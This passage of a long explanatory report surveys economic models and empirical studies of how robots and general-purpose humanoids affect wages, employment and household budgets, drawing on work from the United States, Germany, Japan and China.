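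With many goods and many kinds of workers, Caselli and Manning's result requires four conditions. Doubling all inputs must double output, markets must be competitive, the interest rate must stay the same, and investment goods such as machines must not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. But the average wage could fall if robots became much better at serving consumers while the factories that make robots didn't improve. Robots would then become more valuable, and the gain could go to the people who already owned them.

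The average wage can rise even when some workers lose much of their pay. In the task example, suppose a sixth of the workers can do only the tasks that robots have just taken over. No employer will pay them more than a robot costs, so their wage falls from 1.38 to 0.615. In the long run everyone else earns 1.63. If the original wage was the American median of $1,232 a week, the displaced workers now earn about $548 and the others about $1,449. The average has risen by 5 per cent, to about $1,299, but one worker in six has lost more than half of their pay.

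Caselli and Manning point out that a tax on the winning workers could compensate the losers without a tax on robots. Retraining would also work, because everybody would earn 1.63 if the displaced workers could do the remaining tasks as well as anyone else. Caselli and Manning prove a general version of this result, in which all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations.

They think free movement between occupations is a reasonable approximation over long periods. In *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning compares American occupations between 1980 and 2012 and finds that employment changed enormously while relative wages changed only modestly. Much of this movement comes from young people avoiding shrinking occupations, which is little help to a 50-year-old warehouse worker who has already chosen a career.

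Work can also become less stable even if the average wage holds steady. Fornino and Manera (2020) model firms whose robots can do everything workers can. The firms still hire people, even when people cost more, because demand is unpredictable and changing the number of robots takes time and money. A warehouse might own enough robots for an ordinary week and hire people for the busy ones. When the model is fitted to American manufacturing, cheaper robots cause relatively few job losses, but jobs become shorter and less secure.

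In the task example, the long-run wage gain is more sensitive to competition than to interest rates. If firms used the new technology to limit competition and kept about 8 per cent of revenue as extra profit, the whole gain would disappear. That seems possible if a few companies control the best robot models. For a robot that loses a third of its value each year, the interest rate would have to rise from 5 to nearly 12 per cent to cancel the gain, because wear accounts for most of the cost of owning it. Long-lived assets such as warehouses are much more sensitive to interest rates.

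### Where the money for robots comes from

*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) describes an economy in which better robots can make almost every later generation poorer. People work and save when young, then live on their savings when old. Savers can invest in ordinary machines, which need workers to run them, or in robots, which produce the same goods without workers. They choose whichever earns more, so both must end up earning the same return.

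When robots improve, savers move their money out of ordinary machines. Workers then have less equipment to work with and produce less. If Θ is what a robot produces per unit of investment, and ε is the share of income that goes to machines in ordinary production, the wage is

w = (1−ε) × (ε/Θ)^(ε/(1−ε))

If ε is a third and Θ doubles from 2 to 4, each worker has about 65 per cent less machinery and the wage falls by 29 per cent. The young save a fixed share of their pay, so total saving also falls by 29 per cent.

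People who were young just before the improvement do very well, because they earned the old wage and then get the new, higher return on their savings. Everyone born later also gets the higher return, but on a smaller wage. In this example, they are worse off over their lifetimes unless they save more than half of their pay. Sachs and colleagues show that every generation could gain if the government taxed old people's investment income and gave the money to the young.

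This result conflicts with Caselli and Manning's mainly because the return on saving rises and stays high in Sachs and colleagues' model. In *Robot Arithmetic* the interest rate is constant, so investors keep building machines until extra ones earn no more than before. Sachs and colleagues assume that the thousandth robot is as productive as the first, so the return never falls. They also assume that only the wages of the young can pay for new robots.

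Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, consider this unrealistic, because many American workers spend everything they earn and most saving comes from richer people. They also object that savers in the earlier model can instantly turn factories into robots, and that its robots don't make other equipment more useful. In their own models, capitalists do the saving, sometimes along with skilled workers, and robots make other capital more productive. For example, a company with cheap robots has a reason to build another warehouse, which will need some human workers too.

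In the main model, wages fall at first and rise later, but the recovery "can easily take generations". Income per person eventually grows by 30 to 240 per cent, depending on the version of the model. In some versions robots compete with all workers, and in others only with unskilled workers or in one part of the economy. Inequality rises in every version, partly because workers who can't save don't own any robots.

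The task example shows why the recovery can take so long. After robots take over more tasks, the wage returns to 1.38 only when their number has grown from 1.5 to 1.91 units, an increase of 28 per cent. That takes about two and a half years if the stock of robots grows by 10 per cent a year, but more than 12 years if it grows by 2 per cent. Robots may also keep learning new tasks. If their share of tasks rises from 50 to 60 per cent once the wage has recovered, the wage falls again, to 1.16. A long series of improvements could therefore keep wages down for decades, even though each one would eventually raise them.

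In this model, workers do worst when software improves quickly and factories expand slowly. Robot makers that take years to increase production may delay some job losses, but they also delay the growth in output that would bring wages back up.

### When robots can do every essential task

All of these recoveries depend on people still having something scarce to sell. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can eventually do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, which for physical work includes the energy they use. It divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, such as producing energy or delivering goods, without which the economy can't keep growing, and "supplementary" ones, such as live performance and hospitality. As computing power grows, machines take over all of the bottleneck tasks, though people may keep doing some of them. Some supplementary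 work may stay entirely human.

From then on, no worker can earn more than it would cost to replace them with a machine. The limit also applies to singers and waiters, because a high enough wage would make their work worth automating. But pay doesn't fall to zero, because the computing power needed to replace a person has other uses.

Meanwhile, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If people and machines each produce 1 unit of output, workers get half of all income. If the machines' output then grows to 99 units while people still earn 1, workers get 1 per cent, although their pay hasn't changed.

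Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines arrived. A group of workers could always move to a zone without the new machines and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they stay in the rest of the economy only if their work is worth at least as much there.

If a chair takes three hours to make at $30 an hour and needs no paid materials, it costs $90, and an hour's pay buys a third of it. If robots do the same three hours of work for $1 an hour, the worker's wage also falls to $1, but the chair costs $3, so an hour's pay still buys a third of it. Robots may make other goods much faster than people did, and an hour's pay would then buy more of those than before.

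Suppose the chair also needs $20 worth of wood, and that the price of wood stays the same. Before robots, the chair cost $110, and an hour's pay bought 27 per cent of it. With robots, the chair costs $23, almost 80 per cent less, but an hour's pay is only $1 and buys about 4 per cent of it.

Land has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a farming economy produces 1 unit of output, of which workers get 0.70 and landowners get 0.30. Each additional worker adds less output than the one before because the amount of land is fixed. Then robots that can do all the farm work become available at a cost of 0.50 each.

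| | Before robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Rent to landowners | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Cost of robots | 0 | 1.03 |
| Total output | 1.00 | 2.19 |

Farmers add robots until one more is worth only 0.50, and then nobody will pay a person more than that. Output and rents more than double, but wages fall by 29 per cent. Caselli and Manning accept that their result can fail in this way, and give the example of a rare earth needed to make robots, whose owners could take the gains.

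Restrepo also accepts that his argument about the zone fails when resources are scarce, since its workers would have to compete with the machines for land and energy. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because advanced machines would help to increase the supply of both. This is more convincing for energy than for land near a city centre. He adds that the total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, as it does here, from 1.00 to 1.16. That increase helps a farmer who owns land but not a farm worker who rents a room.

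Wages also depend on how the economy reaches full automation. If computing power is the main limit, Restrepo finds that automation spreads gradually and total wages rise along the way. If software is the limit and computing power is plentiful, a breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. Workers can move to other tasks that use their skills until machines learn the last of these, and then their pay drops suddenly. For physical work, the number of robots would matter much as computing power does. A VLA update could reach a million existing warehouse robots in days, but building a million new ones would take longer and give workers more time to adjust.

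Caselli and Manning briefly consider the most extreme case, in which robots match people at everything and nothing else is scarce. Wages would eventually fall to zero, but so would all prices. They call this "total abundance" and say their method can't show how an economy would get there.

### Who would buy what the robots make?

A common objection to automation is that companies that lay off workers also lose customers, but a single company has little reason to take this into account. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earns $64,000 a year with a robot that costs $40,000 a year, and its workers spend 1 per cent of their pay on its products. The firm saves $24,000 and loses $640 in sales. Other firms lose the remaining $63,360 in sales, and they may be making the same calculation about their own workers.

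Caselli and Manning reply that firms automate to cut costs, and lower costs usually lead to lower prices. Customers spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs in both existing and new occupations. Manning argues that past predictions of mass unemployment were wrong because the people who lose their jobs are easy to see, while the people who gain work are scattered across the economy.

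In the example, the $40,000 goes to the people who build, finance and maintain the robot, and the $24,000 goes to customers through lower prices or to the firm's owners as profit. Total spending falls only if these people spend less than the worker did. If they save a fifth of the money, $12,800 isn't spent in shops. Total spending still doesn't fall if somebody borrows that money to build a house or another robot. But if businesses are too worried about future sales to invest, this can cause a recession, and lower interest rates may not prevent it.

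The demand argument is therefore stronger as a warning about a sudden wave of layoffs than as a claim that automation must lead to permanent mass unemployment, because wages and prices have time to adjust over the long run. Caselli and Manning say their reasoning may not be "watertight". It depends in particular on competition, since a firm with no rivals can keep its prices high and pay the savings to its owners, who may spend much less of them than customers would.

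In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues do find that the harm can be permanent. In their model, smart machines can over time "undermine their customer base" and leave everyone worse off. Sachs and colleagues explain that this happens through lower wages, as in their own model of robots and saving. In the long run, workers in that model may earn too little to save, so the economy invests less and eventually produces less. Selling to rich customers instead wouldn't solve this problem unless those customers also paid for new investment.

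In Restrepo's fully automated economy, output keeps growing as fast as computing power, even though workers receive almost none of the income. The owners of the machines can buy the output themselves or use it to build more machines. If he is right, companies could eventually do without workers as customers as well as employees, so self-interest won't necessarily lead them to protect workers' incomes.

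## What happened to jobs and wages when earlier robots arrived?

In theory, robots can raise or lower wages. Economists' studies of factory robots, with data going back to 1978, have found widely different results across countries. In the United States, employment and wages fell in the areas most exposed to robots. Germany lost factory jobs but gained about as many in services. In Japan, industries whose robots became cheaper employed more people.

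### Measuring American job losses with European robots

Simply comparing towns with many robots to towns with few can be misleading. If a car plant buys robots because orders are booming, robots will seem to create jobs. If it buys them because it is losing money and needs to cut its wage bill, they will seem to destroy more jobs than they do.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, got round this problem by using data on robots in Europe. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each zone was to robots:

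exposure = Σ (share of the zone's workers in industry i) × (robots added per thousand workers in industry i)

The sum covers 19 industries and leaves out robots that an industry would have added just by growing. If carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a zone where 20 per cent of people work in car plants has an exposure of 2, compared with 0.2 for a zone where 2 per cent do.

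The robot numbers in this formula come from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If carmakers in France and Sweden were also buying robots, the likely reason is that robots had become good at building cars, not that something had happened in Detroit. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the European figures to predict where robots would be installed in the United States, a method economists call instrumental variables, and then measured how jobs and wages changed with the predicted number of robots.

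The method would fail if something else had hit the same industries on both continents, such as competition from China. But within manufacturing, the industries that added the most robots tended to see smaller increases in Chinese imports. The exposed zones had also followed similar trends to other zones between 1970 and 1990, and the results hold without Detroit, the most exposed zone.

American employers added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone reduced the share of people there who had jobs by 0.39 percentage points, and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to other zones. That is about six lost jobs per robot. Many of these losses were outside the factories, because people who had lost work or pay spent less in local shops and on local builders.

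The national effect is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and receive some of the profits. To estimate it, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assume, among other things, that robots cut costs by 30 per cent and that one robot does the work of three people. They conclude that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and reduced wages by 0.42 per cent. That is 3.3 jobs per robot, and about $5 a week for someone on today's median wage. They advise treating the national figures with more caution than the local ones.

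When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data to 2014, they found local job losses about 40 per cent smaller, and wage losses about 40 per cent larger, than in the original period. They suggest that some of the lost jobs came back as wages in the affected areas kept adjusting. A local economy can therefore recover many of the jobs it lost while its workers still earn less than they would have without the robots.

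### Factory losses and service gains in Germany

Graetz and Michaels, who measured the fall in robot prices, also compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 per cent over the period, and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

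The estimated productivity gain may be too high. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025) combined more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found that robots had raised productivity slightly at best. It also found strong signs of publication bias, with studies that reported gains more likely to be published. A small productivity gain would help explain why robots haven't done more for wages.

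Total employment can also stay steady while many jobs move between industries. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries. Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. For each additional robot, districts lost about 1.7 factory jobs but gained about 2 jobs outside manufacturing, a small net gain of 0.3 jobs.

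Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security, rather than in restaurants or hairdressing. This suggests that they came from spending by local companies, not by richer consumers. The gains were linked mainly to robots in the car industry. Germany exports many cars, so some of the offset may have come from foreign customers, and a country without such an industry might not get it.

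The German offset is uncertain. With the standard errors that Dauth and colleagues adopt for this kind of regional comparison, the 95 per cent ranges for the factory losses and the service gains both include zero. The net effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half. Even a loss of two would be much smaller than the loss of six jobs per robot in the American zones.

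### Cheaper robots in Japan

The German and American studies count robots. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) is more relevant to the question of cheap robots because it uses Japanese prices for each kind of robot from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots fell in price much more than assembly robots did. Vehicle makers use a lot of welding robots, while electronics makers mainly use assembly robots, so robot prices fell more for vehicle makers.

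Across 13 industries, a 1 per cent lower robot price was associated with 1.54 per cent more robots and 0.44 per cent more employment. Industries with cheaper robots also produced more, and most of the extra output was sold in Japan rather than exported. Employment rose by similar amounts for workers with and without degrees, and for those under 35 and over 50.

These effects are large for a machine that makes up so little of a factory's costs. If robots account for 2 per cent of costs, making them 10 per cent cheaper directly saves only 0.2 per cent, yet Adachi and colleagues' estimates imply that product prices would fall by 2.6 per cent. That result excludes electrical machinery, which has less consistent price data, and the effect on prices is no longer significant when that industry is included. Adachi and colleagues also treat a falling robot price as a sign of better technology, so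 their estimate combines the effects of cheaper robots and more capable ones. These can push wages in opposite directions, and the Japanese data can't separate them.

The industry figures also don't show where the extra workers came from. If vehicle makers hired people away from furniture makers, employment in the vehicle industry would rise without raising total employment in the country. Adachi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for local areas, where moves between industries within an area cancel out. They found that one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by 2.2 per cent, and calculated that the equivalent figure in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study is a fall of 1.6 per cent.

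| Country | Period | Change in local employment from one more robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–2007 | −1.6% |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Japan | 1978–2017 | +2.2% |

Nobody has fully explained these differences. Japan adopted robots unusually early and makes its own, according to a column from RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. Jobs making robots aren't the whole explanation, though, because Adachi and colleagues still found gains after excluding those workers.

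Labour institutions may also matter. In German districts where union membership was below the median, factory job losses were about three times as large as in other districts. Dauth and colleagues don't claim that unions caused the difference, since the districts may differ in other ways and the estimates are imprecise. But the pattern is consistent with the larger losses in the United States, where unions are weaker.

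### Why companies with robots often hire more people

Companies that buy robots generally add workers, as robot makers often point out. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) cites studies from France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States that mostly found this. In its own data on Dutch firms between 2009 and 2020, companies that adopted robots produced about 15 per cent more than similar companies that didn't, and employed 4 per cent more people.

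Some of the growth, however, comes from competitors. Suppose a furniture maker with 1,000 workers buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 1,040. Its rivals, which employ 1,500 people between them, lose orders and cut 60 jobs. The robot buyer has grown by 4 per cent and its rivals have shrunk by 4 per cent, so a study that compares them will find that robots raise employment by about 8 per cent. But the industry as a whole has gone from 2,500 workers to 2,480.

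French and Spanish studies found that employment fell at firms whose competitors had adopted robots, and Acemoglu and colleagues found the same in the Netherlands. Companies that buy robots are also often more productive already and might have grown anyway. Adding up the hiring at these companies therefore doesn't give the effect on a country's employment.

Workers can also end up with a smaller share of a company's income even when its workforce grows. At the Dutch companies, that share fell by about 5 percentage points. For example, if a company's income grew from €100 to €115 and the workers' share fell from 60 to 55 per cent, the total wage bill would rise from €60 to about €63, while the amount left for the owners would rise from €40 to almost €52.

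Within the companies that bought robots, wages fell by 5.4 per cent for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as routine blue-collar work, and rose by 3.4 per cent for everyone else. Much of that gap arose because these companies already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker's pay with the same person's pay at other times, the loss shrank to about 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent.

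The one per cent wage figure includes only people who have a job. Workers whose tasks robots could do also became less likely to stay employed and worked fewer hours, so their average income must have fallen by more than their hourly pay.

### What the average study finds

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) combined 644 estimates of robots' effect on employment from 33 studies, and 195 estimates of their effect on wages from 19 of those studies. The average effect was minimal, but results were worse in some settings, including the United States and manufacturing. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 wage estimates from 55 papers, and the average was also close to zero.

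This is good evidence that factory robots didn't cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence that no one was much affected. The average for the three countries in the table above is a gain of about 0.2 per cent, which doesn't match the result for either the United States or Japan. The estimates also aren't independent, because one paper often contributes dozens of them and many papers rely on the same IFR data.

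The wage results differ in large part because studies cover different countries and use different control variables. *Robots and wages* finds little sign of publication bias overall, but it does find a bias towards negative wage effects in papers about the United States. The true American losses could therefore be somewhat smaller than the published studies suggest, though this doesn't show that any particular study is wrong.

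### What happened to the people whose work robots took over

Dauth and colleagues used German social security records to follow about 720,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. They added up the days each person worked and the money they earned over the next 20 years, then related these totals to the number of robots that the person's industry had added.

The table uses Dauth and colleagues' estimates to compare a worker in a heavily exposed industry (75th percentile), which added about 26 robots per thousand workers, with one in a lightly exposed industry (25th percentile), which added between five and six.

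| Where the person worked | Difference in days worked over 20 years | Difference in earnings, as a share of one year's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original employer | +171 | +43% |
| Other manufacturers | −91 | −37% |
| Services | −50 | −15% |
| Total | +30 | −9% |

Neither total is statistically different from zero. On average, exposed workers spent no more time out of work than others and lost little or no income. They stayed with their original employer for longer, and about 60 per cent of those extra days were in a different occupation. The new occupations generally paid better and involved less routine work.

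The average combines workers who could stay with their employer and workers who had to leave. Dauth and colleagues conclude that those who had to leave typically earned less afterwards and did "not easily recover". The table doesn't show how much an individual lost, because it averages over everyone in an industry, including the many people who never changed jobs.

Machine operators fared worst. Over the 20 years, those in heavily exposed industries earned a total of 41 per cent of a year's pay less than those in lightly exposed ones, or about 2 per cent a year. Workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. The study covers only people who were between 22 and 44 in 1994 and had been in their jobs for at least two years, so it leaves out older workers, who might have found it harder to start again.

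German companies mostly reduced their factory workforces by hiring fewer newcomers. More than half of the lost factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have taken when they started work. Many of them went into services instead, and more went to university rather than into apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think this generation may even have ended up better off.

In the United States, job losses were heaviest among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Employment fell more for men than for women, and men's losses were mostly in manufacturing. Women more often lost jobs in other industries, probably including the shops and personal services that depended on factory wages. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the pay scale. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or doctorate.

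The effects of robots depended on where people lived because robots were concentrated in a few industries. Carmakers owned 38 per cent of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data. The places in Germany most exposed to robots were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, which have large Volkswagen, BMW and Audi plants respectively. Someone who lost a factory job there competed for work with former colleagues, in a town where other businesses depended on the same employer.

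### How far this evidence applies to general-purpose robots

The 750,000 humanoids that IDC expects makers to ship in 2030 might eliminate about 400,000 jobs, based on the American estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot. This figure is adjusted for how much work each robot does. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that a factory robot does the work of three people, while the humanoid in the earlier cost example does half the work of one. Without that sixfold adjustment, the result would be 2.5 million. Even the lower figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the rest of the economy would react to humanoids as it did to factory robots.

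The cost savings, at least, look similar. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that earlier robots saved about 30 per cent, and the humanoid in the example saves almost 40 per cent where a worker costs $30 an hour. If robots that run on VLAs soon become much cheaper than this humanoid, productivity gains should be larger than they were with earlier robots, and wages should be more likely to rise.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, local areas can't easily get more integrators, so much of the benefit of robots goes to integrators and robot makers instead of lowering prices. A VLA that learns a job from a few hours of demonstrations could reduce the need for integrators. More of the savings would then reach customers, but more employers would also find robots worth buying.

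One extra robot per thousand workers is a small change, and Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that jobs and wages may respond differently once robots are widespread. They calculate that if the effects grew in proportion to the number of robots, 5.25 more robots per thousand workers would lower the employment rate by about 1 percentage point, and wages would grow by about 2 percentage points less over ten years. Data from 1990 to 2007 cannot confirm that the effects would stay in proportion.

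The biggest difference may be where displaced workers can go. Because robots were rarely used outside factories, German business services could take in people who no longer found factory work. The growing services included cleaning and security, which a general-purpose robot might also do. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) described the evidence on robots in services as scant, especially in work such as long-term care. The large 2025 reviews of wages and productivity still cover industrial robots, which did not take over most service jobs.

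German companies also adjusted slowly enough to make much of the change by hiring fewer people. If 3 per cent of a factory's workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, the workforce shrinks by about 14 per cent in five years and 46 per cent in 20, without any dismissals. A company that wanted to cut half its jobs in five years would therefore have to dismiss many workers, who would be looking for new jobs while other companies were making the same cuts.

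## Could people use their own robots to live on less or earn an income?

Workers who lose a job to a robot usually need to find another employer. If a family could afford a capable robot, it might need less income, because the robot would do work the family now pays for. The family might also sell the robot's work to other people.

People hoped robots could help them live on less before VLAs existed. In the 2005 blog post *why am i trying to build a robot anyway*, a robot builder argues that someone who already owns a house needs money mainly for food. The builder writes, "You need to learn to provide food for yourself, without using money." Growing potatoes by hand would only replace an office job with a gardening job, so a robot would have to do the gardening. More recent enthusiasts also want robots to cook, clean and make repairs. Aron Frishberg, who founded the robot cleaning service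 Gatsby, calls housework "the largest unpaid job in human history", according to Gadget Review's *Gatsby’s Robot Housemaid Makes First U.S. House Call*.

Critics mostly doubt that the robots will be good enough. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" in Fortune's *Home robots*. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, thinks robots won't be able to clean homes effectively for another decade. His estimate may be too cautious, given how quickly success rates rose during 2026. Even a robot that did every chore perfectly might save a family much less money than they expect.

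### Robots in homes today

In July 2026 Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoids to people's homes to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the rubbish for $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. They can't climb stairs, and people mostly decide where the robots should vacuum. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, expects to phase out human technicians around 2028 or 2029.

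For now, one trained operator controls the robot together with the AI throughout each visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. If a robot did 1,500 hours of paid cleaning a year for three years, its hardware would cost about $11 an hour. That leaves less than $19 an hour for the operator, transport, repairs and insurance, so Tau may well be losing money. But Tau also gets video of real homes, which it uses to train its models.

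PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that an adult has to stay at home throughout the visits, so a parent who lives alone with a child can't go out to work while the robot cleans. Gatsby, which uses other companies' robots, charges $150 for a cleaning, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*. Fortune puts a human housekeeper at $170 to $220 a visit, so a Gatsby customer saves $20 to $70 a visit if the robot cleans as well as a person.

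Few families own such a robot yet. 1X expects to start delivering NEO to private buyers before the new year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. As of August, the company hadn't said which chores NEO would do without human help (OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*). The SO-101 hobby arm is much more limited. Yu and Qiu tested it only on tabletop tasks, and most housework requires a robot that can move around or use two hands.

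### What ten hours of housework are worth

Economists value housework either by what a cleaner or cook would charge for it or by what the person could have earned in the same time. In *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (2016), Benjamin Bridgman used domestic workers' wages and calculated that including household production would have raised US gross domestic product by 37 per cent in 1965 and 23 per cent in 2014.

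American adults spend an average of about two hours a day on household activities such as cooking, cleaning and gardening, according to the American Time Use Survey. Looking after children and relatives takes additional time. In Britain, people aged 15 to 64 spend about 43 per cent of all their work and study time on unpaid domestic work, according to Scimex's *AI could help us cut down 39% of our chores* (2023).

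For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much unpaid housework and care machines could take over. On average, the experts expected that within ten years automation could save 39 per cent of the time people spend on this work. Their estimates ranged from 59 per cent for grocery shopping to 21 per cent for the physical care of children. The study appeared in February 2023, a few months before RT-2, so the forecasts predate the term "VLA". The forecasts also covered every kind of technology, and online ordering can save much of the time spent on shopping without a robot.

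If their forecast is right, a couple who each do 14 hours of housework a week could save about 11 hours between them. Suppose a $20,000 robot saves them ten hours a week and lasts five years. At $15 an hour, its work is worth $7,800 a year and the robot costs $4,000 a year, so the couple is $3,800 a year better off.

But most of that gain isn't money. The couple saves cash only on services that it used to buy.

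| Hours of help the couple used to buy each week | Cash saved a year | Cash left after paying for the robot | Value of the couple's own time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$4,000 | $7,800 |
| 2 | $1,560 | −$2,440 | $6,240 |
| 5 | $3,900 | −$100 | $3,900 |
| 10 | $7,800 | $3,800 | $0 |

A couple who did all their own housework would therefore have $4,000 less to spend each year but ten more free hours a week. Even the full $7,800 is only 12 per cent of the American median wage of about $64,000, and the $3,800 gain is 6 per cent. If maintenance costs a tenth of the robot's price each year, the gain falls to $1,800, or less than 3 per cent.

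People can earn money in the free hours if someone will pay them to work. Someone who already has a job and can add ten hours a week at $15 after tax will earn the full $7,800. But a worker who has just lost a full-time job already has plenty of free time.

Fortune makes a stronger financial case for the $20,000 NEO. A family that pays a housekeeper $220 a week would spend the price of the robot in under two years. If the robot replaced every visit and lasted five years, the family would save about $7,400 a year. But a family that has just lost its main wage probably can't afford to spend $11,440 a year on cleaning.

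### Rent, potatoes and care

The largest household expenses are for things a robot can't make. The average American household spent $77,280 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Expenditure Surveys.

| Spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Housing, including energy | 33% |
| Transport | 17% |
| Food | 13% |
| Insurance and pensions | 12% |
| Healthcare | 8% |
| Everything else | 17% |

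This total excludes income tax. A robot might paint the bedroom, but the landlord will charge the same rent. If it fixes the car, the family still has to buy parts and fuel.

Food looks more promising because about $3,900 of the $10,000 went on restaurants and takeaways. If a robot cooked well enough to replace all of those meals, and the ingredients cost a third as much, the household would save about $2,600 a year. The average household also spent very roughly $1,900 on services such as cleaning, gardening and childcare. Even if the robot replaced all of those too, the total saving of about $4,500 a year would barely cover the cost of a $20,000 robot.

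Growing food saves less money than cooking it. FarmBot is an open-source gardening machine that moves on rails above a raised bed, where it plants seeds, waters them and destroys small weeds. It costs several thousand dollars, and the largest version covers 18 square metres. Commercial farms produce roughly 5 kg of potatoes per square metre, so a bed that size might yield 90 kg a year. At $2 a kilogram, the potatoes would be worth $180, and someone would still have to dig them up. Herbs and salad leaves would be worth more, but a family can eat only a limited amount of them. The 2005 blog post assumes that its readers own a house, and living off a garden also requires a lot of land.

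Using a robot to care for a relative could save far more. In the United States, a home health aide cost a median of $34 an hour in 2024, according to the Cost of Care Survey by the insurer Genworth and its subsidiary CareScout. Ten hours a week would cost $17,680 a year, more than four times the yearly cost of the robot. But helping a frail person out of bed is one of the hardest household jobs to give to a machine. Tau's robots don't handle medication, and Goldberg warns in CBS News that a humanoid may thrash about as it tries to get up after a fall. A robot could still save some of that money by doing the laundry and cooking, with an aide doing the rest.

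### What washing machines did

People also expected earlier household machines to free them for other work. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a 1940s test in which a farm wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes to wash a similar load with electrical equipment. In the paper's economic model, better household technology explains more than half of the rise in American women's participation in paid work during the twentieth century.

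Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances saved housewives much less time than people assume. Families stopped employing laundresses, and husbands and children no longer had to carry water or beat rugs. Standards also rose, so people changed their clothes and sheets more often. A housewife with a washing machine could easily do more laundry than her mother had. Joann Vanek found in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that American women without jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 hours in the 1960s.

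The two accounts are easier to reconcile for women as a whole. Valerie Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, estimated that housework and care by women aged 18 to 64 fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, then by another 12 hours by 2005, as many more women took paid jobs. Appliances probably made it easier for women to take those jobs but didn't create them. Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan (2015), in *Why Are Married Women Working So Much?*, give appliances an even smaller role and find that the narrowing pay gap between women and men explains more of the increase in married women's paid work.

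A household robot could give a parent enough extra time to move from part-time to full-time work, if employers are hiring. But if robots are also doing the jobs that the parent could get, the family may benefit from a cleaner house and better meals without earning any more money.

### Renting out a robot

Small investors in China have already tried to earn a living from robots. Lam (2025), in *Humanoid robot rental service booms in China*, describes a business owner in Hangzhou who ordered three Unitree G1 humanoids and then bought four more. Another, Ai Lin, paid $30,000 for his first humanoid after seeing robots dance on television, according to Liu and He, in *China’s humanoid robots have captivated the world*. Ai Lin, who calls today's humanoids "basically oversized toys", rents them out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day for exhibitions, events and marriage proposals. At that price, 68 days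 of bookings would bring in as much as his first one cost.

Competition can lower what owners earn from renting out a robot, because other people can buy the same model. China Securities Journal's *从每天一万三，降到每天三千九！* (2026) reports that renting a G1 with an operator cost 6,000 to 8,000 yuan a day in the second half of 2025 and about 3,000 yuan in October 2026. Wang Haobo, who co-founded a robot entertainment company, attributes the drop to new suppliers, rising production and small firms that rent out idle robots cheaply. Customers are also harder to impress, and many now want a group of robots rather than one or two.

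A G1 sells for 85,000 yuan in a Beijing shop. If it lasts three years and maintenance costs a tenth of its price each year, owning it costs about 36,800 yuan a year. Suppose the owner gets 100 days of bookings at 3,000 yuan and spends 1,200 yuan a day on an operator, transport, insurance and advertising. The yearly profit is

100 × (3,000 − 1,200) − 36,800 ≈ 143,000 yuan

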